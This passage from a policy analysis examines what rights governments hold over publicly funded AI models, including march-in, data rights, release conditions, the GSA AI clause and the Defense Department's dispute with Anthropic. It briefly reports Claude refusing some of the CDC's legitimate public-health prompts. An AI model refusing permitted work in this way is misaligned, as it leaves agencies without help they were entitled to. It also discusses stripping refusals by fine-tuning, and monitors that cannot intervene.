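Supporters of march-in argue that it can influence companies even when no agency uses it. If the start-up in the chemistry example knows that the NSF could license its competitors, it may lower its prices or grant a licence voluntarily. Several people GAO interviewed valued march-in for this reason, and officials at the Defense Department, NASA and the NIH had told GAO much the same in 2009. NIST writes that some agencies considered march-in and then "worked with the parties to find an alternative solution".

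These are opinions and general statements, and none identifies a deal that would not have happened otherwise. Such deals may exist without being publicly known, because march-in proceedings are confidential and a company that gave way would have little reason to publicize it. Xtandi's reported price, however, rose from about $129,000 a year when campaigners first petitioned to around $190,000 in 2022. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but they give no sign that the petitions worried the manufacturer.

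The best example of a successful threat involved section 1498 rather than march-in rights. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the government wanted to stockpile the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, and Health Secretary Tommy Thompson threatened to override Bayer's patent. Bayer cut its price from $1.77 to 95 cents a tablet for an order of 100 million. Thompson had advantages that an agency considering march-in lacks. The government was the buyer, other companies already made the drug, and section 1498 would have let the government buy from them without waiting for Bayer's appeals.

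A threat strong enough to change an owner's behaviour will also worry investors. Brian O'Shaughnessy, who chairs the Bayh-Dole Coalition's board, told Higher Ed Dive that action against Harvard would make it riskier to license any federally funded university technology. The size of that effect is unknown. ASPE (2024), a brief from the health department's policy office, found little direct evidence about the effects of march-in because no agency has ever used it.

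March-in is probably a weak threat to AI developers, because a competitor with a licence would still have to build its own model. The Navy would have much more leverage over the company that built its engine model if the Navy held a copy of the weights and government-purpose rights. It could then threaten to move the maintenance work to a rival, which could start within weeks, unless the company lowered its price.

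### Which precedents fit model weights

In each of the government's more successful cases, it already had something that it might lack with an AI model.

| Earlier use | What made it possible | What the government would need for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Free access to articles | Authors deposit their manuscripts | A duty to deposit the weights, under a clause that clearly covers them |
| Buying patented goods under section 1498 | Another supplier can make them | A copy of the weights, because the section does not cover trade secrets |
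| Buying rifles from a second maker | The Army held the technical data | Delivery of the weights, and a licence to any private base model |

The rifle precedent may apply even more strongly to model weights. A contractor that receives a model's weights and code can run exactly the same model as soon as it has suitable chips, whereas FN needed a factory, skilled workers and time to reproduce Colt's design from drawings.

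Public access to articles is the better precedent for grants. An agency that wanted the chemistry model could require the university to deposit the weights before the final payment, as the NIH requires researchers to deposit their manuscripts. The agency would not need to prove that the start-up was charging too much, and it would have the weights while they were still useful. But the requirement has to be in the original award, because otherwise the start-up's investors will have paid for exclusive rights that the agency now wants to weaken.

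Of these rights, compulsory patent licensing is the least suited to model weights. Even if an agency finally granted a march-in petition for a drug, the decision would help AI researchers only where a patent was their main obstacle.

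## Whether these rights can stop, delay or compel deployment

Almost every right described so far lets a government use a model or help others to use it, but very few let it delay a developer's release. An agency with unlimited rights in a set of weights may publish them, but it can't use those rights to stop the developer from publishing them, even if it thinks publication would be dangerous, because the rights don't restrict the developer. The federal-purpose licence, government-purpose rights and the free patent licence don't restrict the developer either.

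Owning a patent is different because the owner can forbid others to use the invention. If the NSF took title to the training method in the chemistry example, it could refuse to license the method and sue companies that used it. But the university would usually keep a free licence to its own invention, and running a finished model does not repeat the patented training. Taking title might therefore slow a competitor's next model, but it would not keep the existing one off the market.

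Marching in on "health or safety" grounds always means granting another licence. That helps when someone is withholding a benefit, such as the chemistry method in an epidemic, but not when the technology itself is dangerous. If a funded method produced models that helped people make pathogens, marching in would only increase the number of companies producing such models.

March-in could reduce a danger if the funded invention were a safeguard. Suppose a university used a grant to invent a way of removing hazardous biological knowledge from models, and licensed it exclusively to one company. The agency could argue that other developers' models left a safety need unmet, and license the safeguard to those developers. They could then use it, but march-in could not require them to.

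### Terms that can hold back a release

A funder that wants the power to stop or delay a model's release has to write that power into the award or adapt a term meant for something else. The Department of Energy's Genesis template has examples of both.

In the milestone for creating a model, officials can keep or delete a passage requiring the model to show "robustness against adversarial attacks" and to include design features that reduce misuse. If they keep it, the department can refuse to pay for a model that doesn't meet these requirements. The department has ten business days to accept or reject the model. If it rejects the model, it must explain why and give the awardee a chance to fix the problem. But the milestone does not stop an awardee from publishing a model that the department has rejected.

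The template's reporting rules, by contrast, favour release. Each awardee needs a data-sharing plan that lists the models it will release under an open-source licence, with a specific justification for any restrictions. Security is an acceptable justification. But an awardee that became worried late in the project and wanted to withhold a model it had promised to publish would have to ask the department to approve a change to the plan.

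The department can also end an agreement for a missed milestone or a serious breach, and either the department or the awardee can end it without giving a reason on 30 days' notice. Termination stops future payments, so threatening it gives the department strong leverage early in a project but almost none once it has paid for the finished model.

Classification could stop a release completely. The template describes the work as "unclassified, publicly releasable research", but an awardee that thinks a result may need classifying must notify the department, send it the result by registered mail and restrict access to the result. The restriction lapses if the department does not respond within 30 days of receiving the result, or 90 days for information about nuclear energy or the production of nuclear material. The department may review results at any time, but the template does not require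 the awardee to withhold them during a review that the department begins, so the restriction depends mostly on the awardee suspecting that a result needs classifying.

Awardees must also obey export-control law and report violations immediately. These duties may not prevent open release, because the Commerce Department's export rules generally exempt unclassified technology and software that anyone can obtain freely. A developer that could not lawfully send weights to a laboratory in China might still be free to post them publicly, and the laboratory could then download them.

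Some defence contracts contain a stronger restraint. Contracting officers use clause 252.204-7000 when a contract may produce sensitive unclassified information. It requires the contractor to get written approval before releasing information about any part of the contract, and to request it at least ten business days ahead. The wording is broad enough to cover model weights. But the clause exempts projects that the officer has designated in writing as fundamental research, a category that covers much university work.

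Most of these restraints weaken when the money stops.

| Term | What the funder can hold back | How long it lasts after the money ends |
|---|---|---|
| Release test written into the award | The release itself | As long as the award provides |
| Genesis milestone approval | The payment for that milestone | No effect after the last payment |
| Genesis termination | Future payments | No effect after the last payment |
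| Genesis classification review | Access to results that the awardee submits, for up to 30 or 90 days | The department may review results at any time |
| Defence disclosure clause | Any unapproved release of contract information | No end date stated |
| Export controls | Private transfers abroad, but usually not publication | As long as the law applies |
| Genesis approval of foreign transfers (Proprietary appendix) | Private transfers of non-public data | Two years after the project, or no end date for countries of concern |
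| Horizon Europe right to object | Sales and exclusive licences to buyers outside associated countries | Four years after the project |

### The GSA clause

A government can also make a model less safe by overriding limits that its developer thinks necessary. GSA, the central purchasing agency, proposed to do this in the first draft of its AI clause, on 6 March 2026. Subject to Inquiry, a law-firm blog, reports that vendors would have had to give the government an irrevocable licence to use their systems for any lawful government purpose during the contract. The system would not have been allowed to refuse a request on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", although the vendor would not have had to retrain the model or alter its weights.

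Developers can train a model to decline requests, or they can add a separate filter that blocks the question or the answer. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) interprets the draft as affecting filters and other guardrails that operate while the model runs, if they go beyond what the law requires. On that reading, a vendor would have to switch off a filter on questions about pathogens but could leave the trained refusals in place. Few laws require such filters, so nearly all of them would count as discretionary.

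Agencies have a legitimate complaint about refusals. In 2025 the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts, although a public-health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model suitable for the CDC's work, which seems better than a rule against refusals for every agency.

GSA narrowed the licence in its second draft, on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists this change among the new protections for contractors. GSA then issued a final version, effective 19 October, as a "class deviation", a policy that applies without formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the policy will stay in force until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal rule, and that officers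 may add it to existing contracts. Will's account of the final terms mentions neither the licence for any lawful purpose nor the bar on refusals.

The final clause still overrides a vendor's terms of service where the two conflict, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This override matters less without the broad licence. For example, it would override a vendor's ban on using its model for surveillance only if another part of the clause entitled the agency to that use.

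The final clause also lets the government run its own safety tests and suspend its use of a model at any time. It requires the vendor to report any material change that weakens the model's guardrails within seven days. An agency could copy these terms into a grant, but they would let it stop only its own use of the model. The developer could still supply the model to everyone else.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

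The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded similar freedom in its own contracts. It had been using versions of Claude made for national-security work. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI makes possible.

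The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply its models without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March.

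The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled for the company on most of its claims. It found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a proper chance to respond. It also held that Anthropic did not fit the first statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The department remained free to choose another vendor.

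On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government in the other case, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national-security risk in its systems (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

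The department's best argument is that soldiers need to know in advance what their software will do. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". A department official also claimed that Anthropic had suggested officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception, which nobody would want to do in the middle of an operation.

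The evidence before the court showed that once a model was deployed, Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The two bans were purely contractual. If a commander had ignored them, the department could have faced a legal dispute, but Claude would have kept running. The government later argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update.

### Usage limits on funded models

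The GSA clause and the Anthropic dispute both concern services the government buys, and neither settles what happens when public money pays for a model's development. A publicly funded developer would probably be in a weaker position than Anthropic, which could refuse a new contract term because the government had no prior right to use Claude as it liked.

A developer that accepts a standard award grants the government's licence at the start. If the Navy has government-purpose rights in the engine model, it may use the weights in any activity to which the government is a party, and the company could not add a ban on surveillance two years later. Under a grant, the federal-purpose licence would have much the same effect if it covers weights, since surveillance by a federal agency is a federal purpose. A developer that wants permanent limits on use has to negotiate them before signing, which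 is realistic for an other transaction agreement but much less so for a standard grant.

An agency with a copy of a model can also fine-tune it to remove its trained refusals. Even the restricted licence for privately funded defence software allows the government to modify the software. A company that relies on those refusals to prevent misuse would need a contract term against removing them, and it would have no way of checking whether the agency complied.

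### When an agency holds its own copy

Once the government holds its own copy of a model, it takes on most of the work of keeping the model safe. The developer can test the model before delivery but may know nothing about how officials use it afterwards. The national-security versions of Claude have a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. If an official used such a model to plan something illegal, the agency itself would have to notice.

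Correcting a fault in a model the Defense Department uses takes longer than correcting one on the developer's own servers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains that Anthropic must train a new model to replace a deployed one, because it cannot patch the model as it would ordinary software. Cloud providers and the department then test the replacement before approving it. This testing guards against a bad update, but the department may keep using the flawed version while it checks the replacement.

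A developer that discovers a serious fault in its model usually cannot make the agency stop using it. The federal-purpose licence and the government's free patent licence are both irrevocable, so the developer can only warn officials. An agreement could require the agency to suspend a version within, say, 48 hours of a warning, unless a named official decides in writing that it must stay in use.

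Government-purpose rights let an agency pass a model's weights to other contractors, so a model that began on one secure machine might end up with five companies. Each extra copy is another target for thieves. The Navy should therefore record who holds the weights, set a security standard for each holder, and tell the developer promptly about any theft.

Responsibility for the resulting harm is less clear. Under the Genesis template, the awardee's indemnity does not cover liability caused by the direct fault or negligence of government staff. If an official left the weights on an unprotected server and they were stolen, the department could not make the awardee pay. Someone harmed by the stolen model might still get nothing from the government, because federal law bars many negligence claims that challenge officials' policy judgements.

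### Why nobody can recall published weights

Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, anyone can download a trillion-parameter model in about four and a half hours, and a small biology model in a few minutes. The developer can delete its own copy and ask websites to delete theirs. But a downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, and anyone who has it can pass it on. In 2023 someone leaked the first version of Llama, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to take it down, but people kept sharing it.

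Once a model's weights are published, a court order against using them would bind only the people the court can find. Users also retrain published weights and merge them with other models, so a dangerous ability can remain in a model with a different name. The developer can publish a safer version, but criminals have no reason to switch to it. A developer can withdraw a model within minutes if it has kept the weights on its own servers.

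A funder should be able to delay publication briefly on modest evidence, because a mistaken release may be permanent, while an unnecessary two-month delay sets researchers back only two months. It should need much stronger evidence for a long ban. The case for a delay is weaker if someone else has already published an equally capable model, since holding back the second one would protect almost nobody.

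### A failed test one week before release

Suppose a university and a start-up have used public money to train a protein-design model and plan to publish its weights on 8 March 2027. On 1 March, an outside tester reports that the model failed a biosecurity test because it gives people with little training real help in making a virus more dangerous. The team thinks the test was unfair and wants to publish anyway.

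If the money came from an NSF grant on standard terms, the agency could ask for the weights as data and repeat the test. It could suspend the grant if the team had broken the award's terms, but by then the team would have spent most of the money. The agency could not use its licence to forbid publication. A march-in case could take until December or later and would result only in a licence for another company.

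A defence contract with the disclosure clause would give the officer more power. The team would have had to ask for approval by 22 February. If the officer had not yet given it, publishing the weights would breach the contract. If the officer had already approved the release, it is less clear that they could withdraw approval because of a bad test result. If the officer had classed the project as fundamental research, the team would not have needed approval.

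In a Genesis project, the department could refuse to accept the model, but its ten business days to do so would run until 15 March, a week after the release. Termination without cause would take until the end of the month. The partners' Data Use Agreement might matter more. Under it, they must test for dangerous uses before release and may withhold a high-risk model, but they are not obliged to withhold one that fails the test.

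In an open Genesis project, a partner laboratory could delay publication by declining to agree on the open-source licence until the team had fixed the model. It could also argue that a model with a serious safety fault was not yet final, so the duty to publish had not begun. The start-up might call this bad faith, but it would have trouble resolving the dispute quickly.

If the public contribution had been only computing time, the facility could have closed the team's account while the model was training. Once the team had copied the finished weights elsewhere, closing the account would not have stopped or delayed deployment.

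A Horizon Europe grant would normally let the team delay release for security reasons but not require it to. The funding body's right to object would not apply to open release, but the team might need approval to publish if the call had strict security rules. An owner such as the Indian Navy could decide not to publish.

In most of these cases, the funder's best option on 1 March would be to call the university's president and ask for a delay. A university that depends on federal grants would probably agree, but the start-up might not, especially if it had promised its investors a launch.

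### A release condition in the award

A better option for the funder would be a short condition in the original award. It could bar the team from publishing the weights until a named laboratory had run an agreed test. If the model failed, publication would be held for 60 days, and the agency's head could extend the hold once. The condition would have no force after the last payment unless it survived the end of the funding and carried a penalty for breach.

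Biology already has a precedent for the penalty. President Trump's May 2025 order on dangerous biological research required agencies to add terms to their life-science awards so that an institution that broke the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. That would worry a university far more than losing a final payment. It would worry a start-up less if the company never meant to apply for another grant, so the agency might also require it to repay its award.

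Universities would have reason to object. They often refuse awards that let a sponsor block publication, partly because export rules treat research more leniently when the researchers are free to publish it. Since 1985, federal policy has left unclassified basic research unrestricted except where a statute restricts it. An agency could reduce these objections by applying the condition only to the weights of models that could plausibly help someone cause mass harm, so that researchers could still publish their papers on time.

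Officials might also misuse the power. GSA's first draft would have let the government suspend a model over its "Unbiased AI Principles", and the threat to Harvard's patents came during a political quarrel. A condition that let an agency delay any model it considered "unsafe" would invite similar misuse. The award should instead name the dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and have someone outside the agency test models for them.

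The Constitution may limit these conditions too. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government may control how recipients use its money but may not use that money to control their speech outside the funded programme. A condition on the protein model should be fairly safe under that rule. A condition covering every model the start-up releases would be much easier to challenge, although courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects model weights.

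### Powers that do not depend on funding

Conditions on public funding cannot apply to most frontier models, because private investors pay for them. But a government can sometimes delay a release without any funding right, as the US government did in 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was not a product of federal research grants.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 mainly compels supply. It lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. Hegseth's threat to use it against Anthropic was never tested. The company could have argued that the Act lets the government get an existing product before other customers but not change the terms of sale. The government could have replied that it was ordering the same model, since the two bans were only written terms. Either way, the Act would be poorly suited to stopping the release of the protein model.

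A few older laws do forbid disclosure. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, whoever produced it. In 1979 the government used it to get a court order blocking a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. Patent law also lets the patent office order an inventor to keep an application secret if publication would harm national security. Neither law would stop the team from publishing the protein model, which has nothing to do with nuclear weapons and needs no patent application.

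Congress is considering broader powers that would apply regardless of who paid for a model. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model, but would not set binding federal safety standards for developers to meet.
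- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause to others.

Requiring a regulator's approval before release would solve the main problem in the protein example, because the team could not wait out a slow review. The requirement would also apply after the grant ended. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, whereas a funding agency could put a release test in its next call for proposals.

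The bills might also not cover the protein model, because they are aimed at the most capable general-purpose systems. A specialised biology model can be dangerous with a small fraction of the computing that a leading chatbot needs. Whether a regulator could block it would depend on how Congress defined an advanced model, but a funding agency can attach a release test to any project it pays for, however small the model.
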